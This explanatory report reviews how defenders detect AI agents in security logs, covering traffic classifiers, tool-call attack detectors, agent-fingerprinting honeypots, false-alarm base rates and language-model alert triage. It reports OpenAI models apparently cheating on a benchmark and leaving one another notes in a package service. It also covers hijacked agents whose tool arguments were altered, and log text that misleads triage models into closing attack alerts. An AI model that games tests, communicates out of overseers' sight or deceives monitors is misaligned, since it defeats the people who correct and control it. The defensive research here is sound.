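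The web attacks were easier to detect because the agent sent scans and malicious requests across the network. An agent that writes malware mostly exchanges text with its model and saves files, as it does when it writes any other program, and the harmful part is hidden in the encrypted text. Li and colleagues think the traffic still differs in some ways, such as repeated attempts to get past a restriction and the extra model calls these require. Four of the whole-run methods did relatively well on all three malicious tasks, so a classifier can pick up some of these differences.

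None of the tasks involved moving between an organisation's machines. A login with a stolen password would probably be one of the harder cases.

The scores for scenarios and steps were lower. The best method identified the scenario 72.7% of the time, and the methods often confused scientific research with general question answering, since both consist largely of searching and summarising. For single steps, accuracy ranged from 35.5% to 46.2%. Labelling every step "search" would have scored 25%. Accuracy was lowest on rare steps, including some that a defender would most want to find. Only 10 of about 2,100 test steps were attempts to use credentials, too few to show how well any method detects them.

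These results also depend on where the model runs, because the victim of an outside agent can't see the agent's model calls. When the researchers removed those calls from the traffic, accuracy at identifying the scenario fell by an average of 4.3 percentage points, to between 39.2% and 62.7%.

ANT's scores may also overstate how well it would perform on unfamiliar attacks. The researchers divided the runs of each task at random between training and testing. The 3,114 runs came from only 659 task instances, so many test runs probably repeated an instance used in training.

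### Attacks that change only the content of a tool call

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) measured how much difference such repetition makes. It tested whether a detector can recognise sessions in which an attacker has interfered with an agent's MCP-format tool calls. This corresponds to a hijacked agent rather than one brought in by an intruder.

The main dataset contains 605 harmless sessions and 3,797 attacked ones, based on 80 tasks. The attacker changed the arguments the agent sent to a tool, the tool's response, or both. Zavrak trained detectors on two kinds of information about each call. The metadata was the tool's name, the length of its response and a number computed from the arguments. The content was the arguments and response themselves, which a language model converted into numbers that represent their meaning.

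With metadata alone, the detector had an AUC of 64.0% (guessing gives 50%) on tasks it had not seen in training. With content, the same type of detector reached 91.7%, and a simpler one based on decision trees reached 97.5%. Dividing the sessions at random into training and test sets raised the AUC for metadata from 64.0% to 89.8%, because the detector had learned which tools belonged to which task. Anyone buying or building a detector for agent traffic therefore has reason to check whether it was tested on new tasks.

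The metadata reveals little because an attack can change only the argument of a tool call. Suppose a company's agent has to email a report to the finance director, and an attacker changes the recipient to an outside address. The agent still calls the same email tool, and the tool returns the same short confirmation.

Flow records contain even less than Zavrak's metadata. One encrypted connection to a tool server can carry many calls, and the record includes neither the tools' names nor the length of each response. It does include the time of the connection, which the metadata left out, so 64% isn't a strict upper limit for a network sensor. But timing wouldn't reveal a changed recipient either. To detect such attacks, a defender needs the content of the calls, for example from an MCP gateway.

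Seeing the content of a session isn't always enough to detect an attack. Zavrak's graph-based detector caught 87% of the sessions in which both the arguments and the responses had changed, but only 37% of the sessions in which only the arguments had changed. On a second dataset with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, the best AUC was 78.4%.

The detector may also have scored highly on the main dataset partly because it learned to recognise one model's writing as well as the attacks. Eight models produced the harmless sessions, while all the attacked sessions came from one, GLM-4-Flash. The dataset's attacks mostly did not change which tools the agent used, but an attack that made the agent use a tool it had never used before would show up in the metadata.

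### Behavioural signs of an agent

Hugging Face's responders noticed signs in the July 2026 attack that are more specific to agents than packet sizes are. According to Elastic, the attacker's behaviour looked more like that of an automated loop than that of a careful person. The table lists the signs and other possible explanations for each.

| Sign | In network records | In commands or other content | What else could cause it |
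|---|---|---|---|
| High speed | Visible if each action opens a connection | Visible | A script |
| Several lines of work at once | Visible | Visible | A scanner; a team of people |
| Repeating an action that had already succeeded | Partly visible, as a second similar connection | Visible | A script that always retries; a person who lost their connection |
| A skilled step followed by a malformed or pointless command | Rarely visible | Visible | A person copying commands from an AI assistant |
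| Traces of the agent's task, such as a benchmark's name | Visible only in readable names and addresses | Visible | A person working on the same benchmark |
| Large amounts of invented or incoherent input | Not visible as such | Visible in the application's log | A tool that sends random input to find faults |
| Encryption keys and other evidence left behind | Not visible | Visible in files | A careless person |

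High speed rules out a person typing each command, but it rules out little else. Even on their busiest day, the agents in the Hugging Face attack averaged a pace that a person with a few prepared commands could match.

Repetition is more informative. According to Elastic, agents might repeat an action that already worked because they are working in parallel without knowing one another's results, or because a single agent has lost the earlier result from its context, the text the model can currently read. For example, a machine might log in to a database successfully, then make an identical login four seconds later. The authentication log would show that the first login worked, so the second had no obvious purpose. A flow record would show only two similar connections, which could just as easily come from a program that opens two sessions.

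Malformed commands are usually visible only in EDR records or in the logs of the system that received them. For example, a Kubernetes audit log might show a well-constructed request for a secret, followed by a request for a resource type that doesn't exist. A person who could write the first request is unlikely to make the mistake in the second, but language models sometimes invent names.

Benchmark names were useful in this case because OpenAI's models were trying to cheat on a test. A criminal's agent would have a different goal, but its file names or searches might reveal that goal too. Elastic recommends using all these signs as context for other alerts, not as reasons to block activity. The list comes from one attack, and Elastic doesn't report how often each sign occurs in attacks by people.

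### Decoy services that identify the agent

A defender can also create better evidence with honeypots, decoy systems that have no legitimate users. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes honeypots designed to identify the agent attacking them. To get the fake credentials these decoys offer, an agent has to do something that reveals its model or its harness, the software around the model that runs tools and enforces limits.

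One decoy is an MCP server that prompts visitors for the name of their model before it opens a session. Agents often gave placeholders or the names of retired models. In one run, an agent based on Grok 4.6 tried 123 times under 69 different names. The researchers therefore reject common false names and accept the first other plausible name.

This server also requires short pieces of writing, such as a log entry for a planned change, before it releases the fake credentials. A program compares short sequences of letters in the text with samples from known models and picks the closest match. The researchers tested the method on 15 models with several harnesses and seven kinds of attack. Random guessing would be right about 7% of the time.

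| Evidence | Correct model |
|---|---|
| Declared name | 84–90% |
| Writing style | 36–54% |
| Declared name if valid, otherwise writing style | 90–92% |

Asking for the name as part of the protocol worked much better than planting an instruction for the agent to read. In a comparison across five models, the protocol request got the true name in 14 of 15 runs, while the planted instruction got it in none of 30.

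Another decoy identifies the harness. It leaves a request unanswered for 150 seconds and records when the harness gives up or moves on. It also checks whether requests overlap and whether the agent returns a fake password in shortened form, because some harnesses hide parts of secrets before the model reads them. These checks identified the correct harness out of four in 92% of runs.

Some of this evidence would also appear in flow records. If connections to a slow server repeatedly end after exactly the same length of time, a program with a fixed timeout probably made them, but many ordinary programs have such timeouts. Pasquini and colleagues used the decoys' own logs and left packet analysis for later work because it would require tests with more varied machines and locations.

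Accuracy with the combined evidence barely changed when the researchers tested the method on a harness or a kind of attack left out of its training. They didn't run this test with left-out models. By their description, the writing comparison always returns the closest model it knows, so it would misidentify a new one. Adding a model to the comparison takes only a few sample sessions, but if the defender has no samples, only a declared name can identify the model. In a small trial on real attackers, a decoy identified an agent as DeepSeek V4.1 running in DeepSeek's own harness, neither of which had been in the tests.

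Declared names are easy to falsify. When the researchers told six models to give a false name, the accuracy of identifying them by declared name fell from 95% to 8%, while accuracy by writing style fell only from 81% to 77%. Combining the two methods was 8% accurate, but this rose to 79% when the defender trusted a declared name only if they had writing samples from that model.

All the test sessions came from agents, so the accuracy figures apply only when the defender already knows that an agent is involved. The decoys might help to establish this, since a simple script would probably get stuck when asked to write a log entry. But a person could write one, and the program would match their prose to whichever model was closest.

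Trace, an earlier system that Pasquini and colleagues cite, has the same limit. It identified the model family from shell commands in 98% of sessions, but it chose among seven models in a single attack scenario.

### Scripts, people with AI assistants and sanctioned agents

An intruder's reaction to an obstacle distinguishes an agent from a script better than speed or parallel activity, which a script can match. A script normally stops, repeats the same attempt or moves to the next item on its list, while an agent can write a new tool, as the one in the attack on the European telecommunications provider did. A replacement that appears minutes after the old tool failed therefore suggests an agent. A skilled person could do the same, but would find it hard to keep up that pace on several machines at once.

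A person who uses an AI assistant is harder to distinguish from an agent. If they ask a model for each command and paste it into a terminal, the commands will have the model's style and mistakes. Their written text would also match the model in a test like Pasquini and colleagues'. The remaining difference is pace, because the person needs time to read, paste and sleep. Even this difference disappears if an agent asks the person for approval before each step and the person approves every request immediately. It is then unclear whether a person or an agent is responsible, and the records can't resolve this.

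A sanctioned agent can show every sign in the table. It may use the same model and harness as an intruder's agent, repeat successful actions for the same reasons and make the same odd mistakes. In a company with 200 sanctioned agents and one hostile one, a perfect agent detector would flag all 201 without identifying the hostile one. To find it, the defender has to compare each agent's activity with its assigned task, usual account and permitted systems.

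### When the answer changes the response

The first steps in responding to an intrusion are often the same whether an agent, a person or a script is behind it. If an intruder has used a stolen password to enter a database, the defender has to cancel the password, end the open sessions and isolate the machine that made the login. Delaying this to find out whether an agent was involved gives the intruder more time.

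Knowing whether an agent is behind the traffic matters more if the agent belongs to the organisation, because its owner can stop the run and its session log shows the instructions and commands that network records lack. But identifying the agent as sanctioned isn't a reason to let it continue, which is what OpenAI's responders did after the port sweep of June 27.

If an agent was hijacked, the defender also has to find the document, email or web page that contained the planted instructions. Otherwise the agent may read them again after a restart, even if its password has been changed. There are no planted instructions to find if an intruder only stole the agent's credential and used it from a script.

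If an outside attacker's agent uses a hosted model, the provider may have a record of the whole attack and can close the account, as Anthropic did with GTG-1002. A victim who can identify the model has some idea whom to contact. Identifying the model is less helpful if anyone can download it, because the attacker may be running it on their own machine.

The distinction also affects how responders search for other compromised machines. A script tends to leave the same commands and files everywhere, so a search for those can find the other machines. An agent may have used a different method on each machine, and a search for exact commands would then miss many of the machines. Responders would do better to search for use of the stolen credentials and for connections to the destinations the agent contacted.

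## Why do these indicators raise so many false alarms?

Intrusions are rare, and harmless activities that resemble them happen every day. A detector can correctly classify 99.9% of harmless machines and still raise thousands of false alarms for each real intrusion. Sanctioned agents add to these false alarms because their work includes contacting new sites, logging in to other systems and calling models.

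### The base-rate argument

The base rate is how common something is among all the cases examined. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) illustrates its effect with a medical test that is 99% accurate and a disease that one person in 10,000 has. In a million people, the test flags 99 of the 100 who are ill, but also 9,999 of the 999,900 who are healthy. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Most people guess a much higher figure because they overlook how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

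Axelsson then applied the calculation to a small computer site, assuming it produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. If a detector catches all 20 and wrongly flags one harmless record in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms are true. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, only about 2% are. Axelsson doubted that detectors could reach the lower error rate while still catching most intrusions.

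The same thing happens when a defender checks hosts instead of log records. Suppose a company checks 5,000 hosts once a day, which makes 1,825,000 checks a year. The detector flags 0.1% of harmless cases (its false-positive rate), so it raises about 1,825 false alarms a year. If an intruder controls one host on one day of the year and the detector has a 90% chance of catching it, precision is 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 1,825), or about 0.05%.

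Now suppose 200 of the hosts run approved agents that trigger the detector on 20% of days. Those hosts produce 40 false alarms a day, while the other 4,800 produce 4.8.

| | No sanctioned agents | Agents on 200 hosts |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms a day | 5 | 44.8 |
| False alarms a year | 1,825 | 16,352 |
| Expected true alerts a year | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Precision | 0.05% | 0.006% |
| Alerts for each true one | About 2,000 | About 18,000 |

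Catching every intrusion would raise precision in the first column only from 0.049% to 0.055%. For half of the alerts to be true, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in two million.

The example lowers precision by assuming such a brief intrusion. If the intruder stayed on ten hosts for five days, the detector would have 50 chances to catch it and would raise about 45 true alerts. Precision would rise to 2.4% without agents and 0.3% with them. An analyst at the company with agents would still read about 360 alerts for each true one.

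### Correct alerts with harmless causes

Many of these false alarms occur when a rule correctly matches what it was written to find, but the cause is legitimate. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports interviews with 21 people from seven security operations centres, the teams that review an organisation's alerts. One interviewee put the share of false positives at 99%. The study found that most false positives were of this kind, which another interviewee called benign triggers. For example, a rule may correctly detect outdated versions of Java, but many companies keep old versions on purpose.

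A false alarm in the stricter sense has no security event behind it. One customer in the study sold a product called a drop table. Every sale set off an alarm for a database attack, because "drop table" is also a command that deletes a table from a database. The security team couldn't turn off the detection rule because a real attack could use the same words.

A sanctioned agent contacting a new domain is a benign trigger. The domain really is new, so a more accurate detector would flag it too. In the invented example, 40 of the 45 daily alarms could be like this, and resolving them requires finding out what the agent's task was.

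Agents may already cause a large share of such alerts, but CrowdStrike has published two different versions of its main figure. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that AI agents now produce 2.5 times as many detection leads (events worth a closer look) as manual activity, which makes malicious behaviour harder to pick out. In another announcement of the same research, CrowdStrike says that leads from agents *grew* 2.5 times as fast as leads from people. Under that version, agents could still account for a small minority of leads, for example if their leads grew by 25% while leads from people grew by 10%. Expert Insights' *AI Agents Now Trigger Risky Endpoint Behavior* (2026) supports the first version and dates it to the first quarter of 2026. Neither version gives the share of these leads that were harmless.

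### Lookalikes and the records that explain them

Most harmless activity that looks like an AI agent moving through the network leaves a record somewhere, though often not in the system that raised the alert. The table lists common examples, along with activity that the usual harmless explanation would not account for.

| Harmless activity | Indicators it can set off | Record that accounts for it | What would still need checking |
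|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scanner | High fan-out; probes of agent gateways | Scan schedule; asset database | Scans outside the schedule |
| Monitoring server | High fan-out; regular polling | The server's list of targets | Contact with a host not on the list |
| Backup | High fan-out; large transfers | Backup job log | A copy sent anywhere but the backup store |
| Software deployment | High fan-out; unusual paths through a service account | Deployment log | A command that isn't part of the release |
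| Migration to new servers | Many first contacts at once | Change record | Machines outside the migration |
| Build system | First-seen destinations; regular polling | Build log, with the repository used | A package or account that the build doesn't need |
| Coding agent | Model calls; new domains; bursts of traffic | EDR; the agent's session log | Use of a credential unrelated to the task |
| Research agent | Many new domains; model calls | The agent's session log | Any login to an internal system |
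| Authorised security test | Potentially all of them | The test's agreed addresses, accounts and dates | Any target outside the agreement |
| Remote-management software | Long outside connections; unusual paths | List of approved tools and their servers | An approved tool that connects to another server |

A record is only useful if the analyst knows it exists. An analyst interviewed by Alahmadi and colleagues described a flood of unusual network traffic that wasted the team's time. It came from a new security tool that nobody had announced. Even the networking team, who sat next to the analysts, didn't know about it. A sanctioned agent that employees can set up in an afternoon is even easier to deploy without telling anyone.

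The record also has to match the machine, not just the type of activity. For example, a malicious copy of remote-management software, which lets IT staff control computers from elsewhere, can behave the same way as an approved copy. Help Net Security's *How RMM abuse gives attackers a way in* (2026) reports that the security company Huntress found attackers using such software in 45% of the endpoint-related incidents it recorded in early 2026.

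Many machines have more than one remote-access tool, so an unfamiliar one isn't necessarily hostile. The security company Acronis examined more than 1.8 million machines that ran its own remote-management product, and 63.1% had at least one other remote-access tool installed, according to Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026). Some of those tools supported routine work, and others may have been left behind after a change of provider. To judge an unfamiliar tool, a defender can check who installed it and which server it contacts.

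### Why baselines suit agents badly

Axelsson divides detectors into two types. Policy detection flags behaviour the defender has ruled out in advance, while anomaly detection flags whatever is unusual for a particular user or machine. Anomaly detection needs a sound model of what is normal. A payroll database is fairly easy to model because it does much the same work every month, but a general-purpose agent is much harder because its behaviour depends on its task.

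In the captures by Li and colleagues, coding tasks averaged about 40 connections per run and web-application tasks averaged 219. Suppose a company's agent has only written code, averaging 40 connections per run with a standard deviation of 5. A detector that flags any run more than three standard deviations above the average would have a threshold of 55, so the agent's first web task would raise a false alarm.

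If the agent has instead done equal numbers of both tasks, the average is about 130 and the standard deviation is about 90. The threshold is then about 400. An intruder who hijacked the agent during a coding task could make it open 190 connections, nearly five times the usual number, without triggering an alert.

A separate baseline for each kind of task would avoid both problems, but flow records don't contain the task, so the defender would have to get it from the agent's session log. New kinds of task would also have no baseline. Zavrak's metadata-only detector did much worse on tasks it had not seen in training.

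An update can change every agent's behaviour on the same day. A new model may run more searches or start more sub-agents, and a new tool adds destinations and logins. Suppose a detector needs four weeks of records to set a baseline, and the agent's vendor changes the model every six weeks. The detector then has a full baseline for the current model only in the last two weeks of each six-week cycle. During the first four weeks, the defender has to accept extra false alarms or relax the threshold.

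Like a fan-out threshold, a baseline can include an intruder's activity. If a hijacked agent is already reading the same customer table every night when the detector starts learning, the detector will treat those reads as normal. Something similar could have happened in OpenAI's research network, where agents began leaving notes for one another in the package service in mid-May. A 30-day baseline that started then would have included the notes as ordinary use. Before turning on any alerts, a defender can reduce this risk by comparing the learned behaviour with what the agent's owner says it should do.

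Some security companies nevertheless see baselines as the best way to monitor agents. In Computer Weekly's *Exabeam* (2025), Steve Wilson of Exabeam argues that organisations should treat agents like employees who might become insider threats, by learning how each agent normally behaves and looking for changes. His main reason is that attackers can easily get planted instructions past filters by writing them in another language or hiding them in an image, but a change in the agent's behaviour might still be noticeable. Exabeam sells this kind of analysis, and Wilson gives no detection or false-alarm rates. His approach is more promising for an agent with one narrow job, such as sorting help-desk tickets, than for a coding agent.

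When an agent's work varies, its permissions are a steadier baseline than its past behaviour. Brian Golumbeck of the security company Optiv told IT Brew that each agent should have a defined scope, and that if it tries anything else, the company using it should stop it or have someone decide whether to allow it. This is policy detection, and it is steadier because a new model doesn't change which databases the agent is allowed to open. But it won't catch a hijacked agent that does harm within its scope, for example by changing only the recipient of an email.

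### How analysts handle the load

Suppose an analyst in the invented example needs 15 minutes to check an alert. Five alerts a day would take an hour and a quarter, but 45 would take more than 11 hours, which is too much for one person in a working day. The company would have to hire more analysts, raise the threshold or leave alerts unread.

Delays in checking alerts are dangerous because intruders can act within minutes. In 27 confirmed cases of password-stealing malware, attackers logged in with the stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after infection, according to Help Net Security's *An average of 8 minutes is all hackers need to log in* (2026), which covers Elastic's latest threat report. Even an analyst who started on the right alert immediately might still be checking it when the attacker logged in.

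Real security teams deal with much larger numbers of alerts. Yang (2024) presented data from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, which has thousands of servers and more than 17,000 users. Its network monitor, Zeek, raised 115 million alerts between 2018 and 2022, or about 63,000 a day if the records cover all five years. The centre also had 227 reports of confirmed attacks, but those span 2002 to 2022, so the two figures can't be used to calculate what share of alerts were real attacks.

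No team reads 63,000 alerts a day, so software has to discard or group most of them first. CrowdStrike's threat hunters, who monitor many companies' networks, process more than seven trillion events a day and reduce them to about 14 million leads. SecurityBrief reports that these leads result in around 36,000 customer alerts a year, or about 100 a day, which is one alert for roughly 140,000 leads. Many leads may come from the same incident, so this ratio is not a false-alarm rate. The sorting still matters a great deal, because no person sees an intrusion that it discards. Each customer alert represents a likely malicious incident, according to Security Management's *Artificial Intelligence Is the Weapon and the Target, CrowdStrike Report Finds*.

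Security staff disagree about how serious a problem false positives are. In a survey of 20 practitioners by Alahmadi and colleagues, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives and two disagreed. One respondent estimated that one in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, while another put it at 50 in 200. The sample was small and not random. An earlier study that the researchers cite found that security staff didn't consider false positives a significant problem. Different definitions of "false positive" may explain part of the disagreement, since someone who doesn't count benign triggers would report far fewer. Dark Reading's *SOC Teams* describes a survey of hundreds of practitioners from Vectra, a company that sells threat-detection software. Those practitioners blamed false positives for burnout and missed threats.

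*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) tested how well 12 analysts at one European security operations centre judged alerts. Each analyst had 30 minutes to judge six real cases from the centre's records and explain each decision. The analysts were right in 83% of their decisions, but they correctly explained fewer than 40% of the correct ones.

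| Case | Correct decisions, of 12 | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled vulnerability scan | 12 | 8 |
| Permitted traffic from developers | 11 | 1 |
| Connection to a C2 server, which the defences blocked | 9 | 5 |
| Malicious script, which the defences quarantined | 10 | 4 |

The analysts did best on the scan because the asset database listed the machine as a scanner. Almost everyone judged the developers' traffic correctly, but only one analyst could say that a firewall rule specifically allowed it. Some confirmed that they had judged by what felt normal. This habit could be dangerous with agents, because a hijacked coding agent's traffic may feel just as normal as an uncompromised one's.

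Participants often complained of missing information, but Moosmann and colleagues found that nearly all of it was in the logs or the asset database, and that participants had struggled to find it in the time they had. Experience and confidence didn't predict good explanations. The most successful participants checked several log fields and compared them with the asset database. The study covers one team and six cases, so its percentages may not apply elsewhere.

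### False alerts, dismissed alerts and broad exceptions

False alerts waste analysts' time, and as their number grows, two more dangerous errors become more tempting. An analyst can dismiss a true alert because a permitted activity seems to explain it, and a defender can write an exception so broad that a real intrusion produces no alert. These errors are harder to count than false alerts because a wrongly dismissed alert looks like a correctly closed case, and an intrusion covered by an exception creates no case.

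OpenAI explained away the true alert of June 27 and let its evaluation continue. A case in the study by Moosmann and colleagues shows how easily this can happen. An internal load balancer, which distributes requests among servers, generated 31,518 log entries in a day for traffic to an address that Windows uses to check its internet connection. The paper classifies the alarm as false, and nine of the 12 analysts agreed. But according to a footnote, this host should never have produced such traffic, and the alarm was true. Because the destination was harmless, the analysts had little reason to ask why a load balancer was contacting it.

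Staff can also dismiss a true alert because they have stopped trusting the tool. Before the theft of card data from the retailer Target in 2013, a new detection product flagged the malware. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that a team in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it, possibly because the staff there were sceptical of the product. They had also turned off a feature that could have deleted the malware automatically. Many teams turn off such features because an automatic response to a false alarm can interrupt the business.

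The main concern with approved AI applications is an overly broad exception, which would have hidden the commands that Elastic found attackers running through Claude Code and ChatGPT. According to DQ Channels, Elastic's threat report is based on intrusions and research from April to September 2026. Help Net Security describes two cases. On a Windows computer, an attacker who had already connected remotely used Claude Code to prepare tools and reach an outside server through a concealed connection. On a Mac, commands run through the ChatGPT desktop application read an internal document about the company's infrastructure, then opened the user's saved passwords. The attackers had gained access before using the applications, so the cases are not evidence of a vulnerability in either one.

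The same report includes 23 confirmed cases of attackers abusing remote-management software, most often ScreenConnect. In one campaign, a hidden copy of ScreenConnect connected to the attacker's server. An exception for ScreenConnect would have covered that copy too, unless the exception was limited to connections to the company's own server.

The company in the invented example could exclude its 200 agent hosts from the detector. False alarms would fall from 45 a day to about five, and precision would return to about 0.05%. But the detector would then miss any intrusion on those hosts, which make up 4% of the total. Intruders might be especially drawn to them, because agents often hold credentials for other systems.

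Elastic Security Labs' *Hugging Face breach* recommends quietening noisy activity by chain of processes as well as by a machine's role, but lists four kinds of event that should still raise an alert when an approved agent causes them:

- a data-processing program or web service starts a shell or a download tool
- a process collects credentials from files or settings
- someone uses those credentials, for example to read other secrets
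- a newly created program or an AI program contacts an unusual destination

A research agent's job is to visit unfamiliar sites, so the alert for unusual destinations is hard to keep on. A defender could reasonably silence that alert for the research agent's process and keep the other three. If most of the 40 daily alarms came from visits to new sites, this would remove nearly as many as excluding the hosts altogether, and an analyst would still get an alert when an agent opened a password file.

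## How can the indicators be combined, tested and acted on?

Weak indicators can add up to strong evidence when they have separate causes. But on a host that runs an approved agent, a single task can set off several at once. The defender then needs evidence that the agent's normal work doesn't produce, such as the use of a decoy password.

### Multiplying the evidence

The likelihood ratio used to detect scanning can also combine different signals. A signal's ratio is the chance of seeing it on an intruder's host divided by the chance of seeing it on a harmless one. Each independent signal multiplies the odds of an intrusion by its ratio. In the base-rate example, an intruder controls one of 5,000 hosts on one day of the year, so the odds before any alert are about 1 to 1,825,000. The table adds three invented signals one at a time.

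| Signal added | Fires on an intruder's host | Fires on a harmless host | Ratio | Probability of an intruder so far | False alarms a year so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual login path | 90% | 0.1% | 900 | 0.05% | 1,825 |
| First-seen outside destination | 80% | 0.8% | 100 | 5% | 15 |
| Call to a model API | 75% | 1.5% | 50 | 71% | 0.2 |

Requiring all three signals would miss many intrusions, because an intruder's host sets off all three only 54% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.75). A defender can instead rank hosts by their combined odds and investigate from the top. A missing signal then lowers a host's rank but doesn't remove the host from the list.

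Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested a similar method in a simulated company modelled on Google's published infrastructure. Each user, machine or service has a risk score *r* between 0 and 1, and a signal of weight *w* raises it to 1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *w*). Three signals with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 raise a risk score from 0 to 0.71, just above the alert threshold of 0.7. To give less weight to rules that fire often, the method divides a rule's score by 1 + *f*/10, where *f* is the number of times the rule fires a day. A score of 0.6 becomes 0.4 if the rule fires five times a day and 0.01 if it fires 590 times.

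With a limit of ten false alarms a day, this method found 49% of the attacks. A milder discount for frequent rules found 10%, and simply adding up the scores found 2%. In a version with tuned rules, passing part of each risk score on to linked accounts and machines raised detection of attacks that crossed several systems from 62% to 81%.

The simulation recorded every system, which few real companies do. Detection by the linked version fell from 97% to 30% on attack types that Canale wrote after tuning the rules. On the real logins from Los Alamos, the methods found red-team activity only once within the limit.

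### When one task sets off every signal

Suppose 200 of the company's hosts run sanctioned agents, and on 20% of days each agent's task requires it to log in to an unfamiliar server, read a new site and call its model. The company would get 40 triple alerts a day from these hosts, or 14,600 a year, compared with the 0.2 predicted in the table.

Multiplying the ratios gives the wrong result because the signals share a cause. Even if an intruder on an agent host always set off all three signals, the combined ratio would be 1 ÷ 0.2, or 5, instead of 4.5 million. The probability of an intruder would then be about one in 365,000.

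If a defender gives less weight to rules that fire often, agents can also weaken those rules on other hosts. When Canale's simulated company installed 300 harmless new programs a day, the rule for first-seen programs lost most of its weight, and detection of attacks that used new malicious programs fell from 70% to 5%. A rule for first-seen destinations could lose weight in the same way if hundreds of agents read new sites. A defender should therefore count how often each rule fires separately for agent hosts and servers.

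### Inventories, scope lists and decoys

The defender must first know which hosts run agents. In Canale's simulation, removing the inventory that linked devices to their owners increased false alarms by 64%. An inventory of agents similarly needs to link each agent to its host and the person responsible for it.

| Measure | What it adds | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of agents | Shows where model calls and new domains are normal | Constant upkeep as employees add agents |
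| Separate identity for each agent | Ties logins and tool calls to one agent | More accounts and keys to manage; long runs may fail when a key expires |
| Separate network segment for each agent | Lets the defender block and record contacts outside it | Firewall changes for every new agent; shared services still connect the segments |
| Written list of hosts and destinations for each task | Replaces "new" with "not permitted" | Owners' time; an outdated list interrupts work |
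| Decoy hosts and credentials | Produce a signal that no legitimate task should cause | Little to set up, but scanners, backups and search tools may touch them |

SANS Internet Storm Center recommends narrow permissions and short-lived credentials for accounts used by programs. Both limit what a thief can do with a stolen credential. Narrow permissions also mean that an agent's request is refused when it tries something outside its work.

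Suppose each of the 200 agents harmlessly contacts something outside its list on 0.1% of days, usually because the list is out of date. These contacts would trigger 73 false alerts a year, compared with 14,600 triple alerts. This reduction depends on limiting exceptions to the lists.

Use of a decoy credential can be strong evidence by itself. If a company has one intrusion a year, intruders use the decoy in 30% of intrusions, and a legitimate program uses it once every five years, the company can expect 0.3 true alerts and 0.2 false ones a year. So 60% of the alerts would be true, although 70% of intrusions would never trigger one. A sanctioned agent might also try the credential while looking for a way around an obstacle, and the company would want to stop that run even though there was no intruder.

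### Alerting on outcomes

Elastic would still alert on four kinds of event under an approved agent, such as the collection and use of credentials. These are outcomes rather than particular techniques. An agent can easily try many variations of a technique, so a rule that matches one exact command may soon stop working. Whichever variation it uses, the agent still has to obtain credentials and use them to reach other systems.

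Detecting credential theft usually requires two records. EDR can show a process reading a cloud key from a settings file, while the cloud or Kubernetes audit log shows how the key was used. A coding agent that reads a key at 10:00 and uses it to release an application at 10:02 may be doing its job. If the same key is then used to request every secret in the cluster at 10:04, the key's owner needs to explain why. Matching the read to the key's later use distinguishes these two cases, which an alert on every read would not.

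Outcome alerts come late. By the time an intruder uses a stolen credential, they may already have reached another system, so a port sweep remains useful as an earlier warning.

Elastic sells these rules and gives no false-alarm rates for them. It used public reports and mock data to replay the Hugging Face attack through a product that uses language models to group alerts into attack chains. The replay shows how the product presents an attack but doesn't test how reliably it would detect one.

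### Triage by language models

Hugging Face uses a language model for triage, which means deciding which alerts a person needs to investigate. The system helped to expose the July attack, but Hugging Face has not published how often it dismisses real attacks or passes on false alarms.

Hugging Face also used models to analyse the attackers' log, which took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried hosted commercial models, but their safeguards rejected the log because it contained attack commands. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. SANS Internet Storm Center recommends testing triage models on real attack material before an incident.

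Small tests have given encouraging results. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), Claude 4.5 Sonnet recognised all 50 true alerts in a set of 100 and wrongly flagged four harmless ones. GPT-5 recognised four of five true alerts in a set of 35, with no false alarms. With only five true alerts, one miss changes the detection rate by 20 percentage points.

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, gave models the harder task of searching the surrounding logs themselves for each of 1,247 alerts before closing the alert or passing it to an analyst. Five common ways of organising such an agent missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the 225 attack alerts. Four of them closed at least 88% of the attack alerts for which their searches found no records, although an empty search may only mean that the agent searched for the wrong thing. Asking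 the model to review its own decision made the results worse. One approach corrected 16 errors but turned 79 correct decisions into errors.

The researchers then built AIDA, in which one agent proposes a decision, another challenges it without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a third decides. AIDA requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to pass it to an analyst. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts, or about 230, to analysts. Judging from the reported scores, about 12 of those 230 were harmless.

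The test contained little variety, however. Two rules for web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless alerts. Passing on only the alerts from those two rules would have missed five attack alerts and raised no false alarms, slightly better than AIDA's result. None of the attack alerts involved movement between machines.

Canale counted the attacks that disappeared entirely from the analysts' queue. Two versions of Google's Gemini removed about 90% of the false alarms, but one left 12 of the 39 detected attacks with no alert, and the other left 17.

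Text in the logs can mislead a triage model, because an intruder controls some of it. In Canale's tests, planted instructions rarely worked, but false claims that the activity was harmless were more effective. When an attacking model could revise its text up to eight times, the smaller Gemini model closed 56% of the attack cases that it had otherwise escalated. The figure fell to 30% when a fixed rule prevented the Gemini model from closing high-risk alerts, or any alert without high confidence.

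In a safer design, defenders decide in advance which alerts the model may close. Canale's complete system sent high-risk alerts straight to analysts and let Gemini 4 judge the rest. Over three simulated two-day periods, false alarms fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day and the model removed no detected attacks, but in three new periods it removed four. Defenders shouldn't rely on a model's stated confidence alone, since every model that Canale fine-tuned gave a confidence of 0.9 for every answer.

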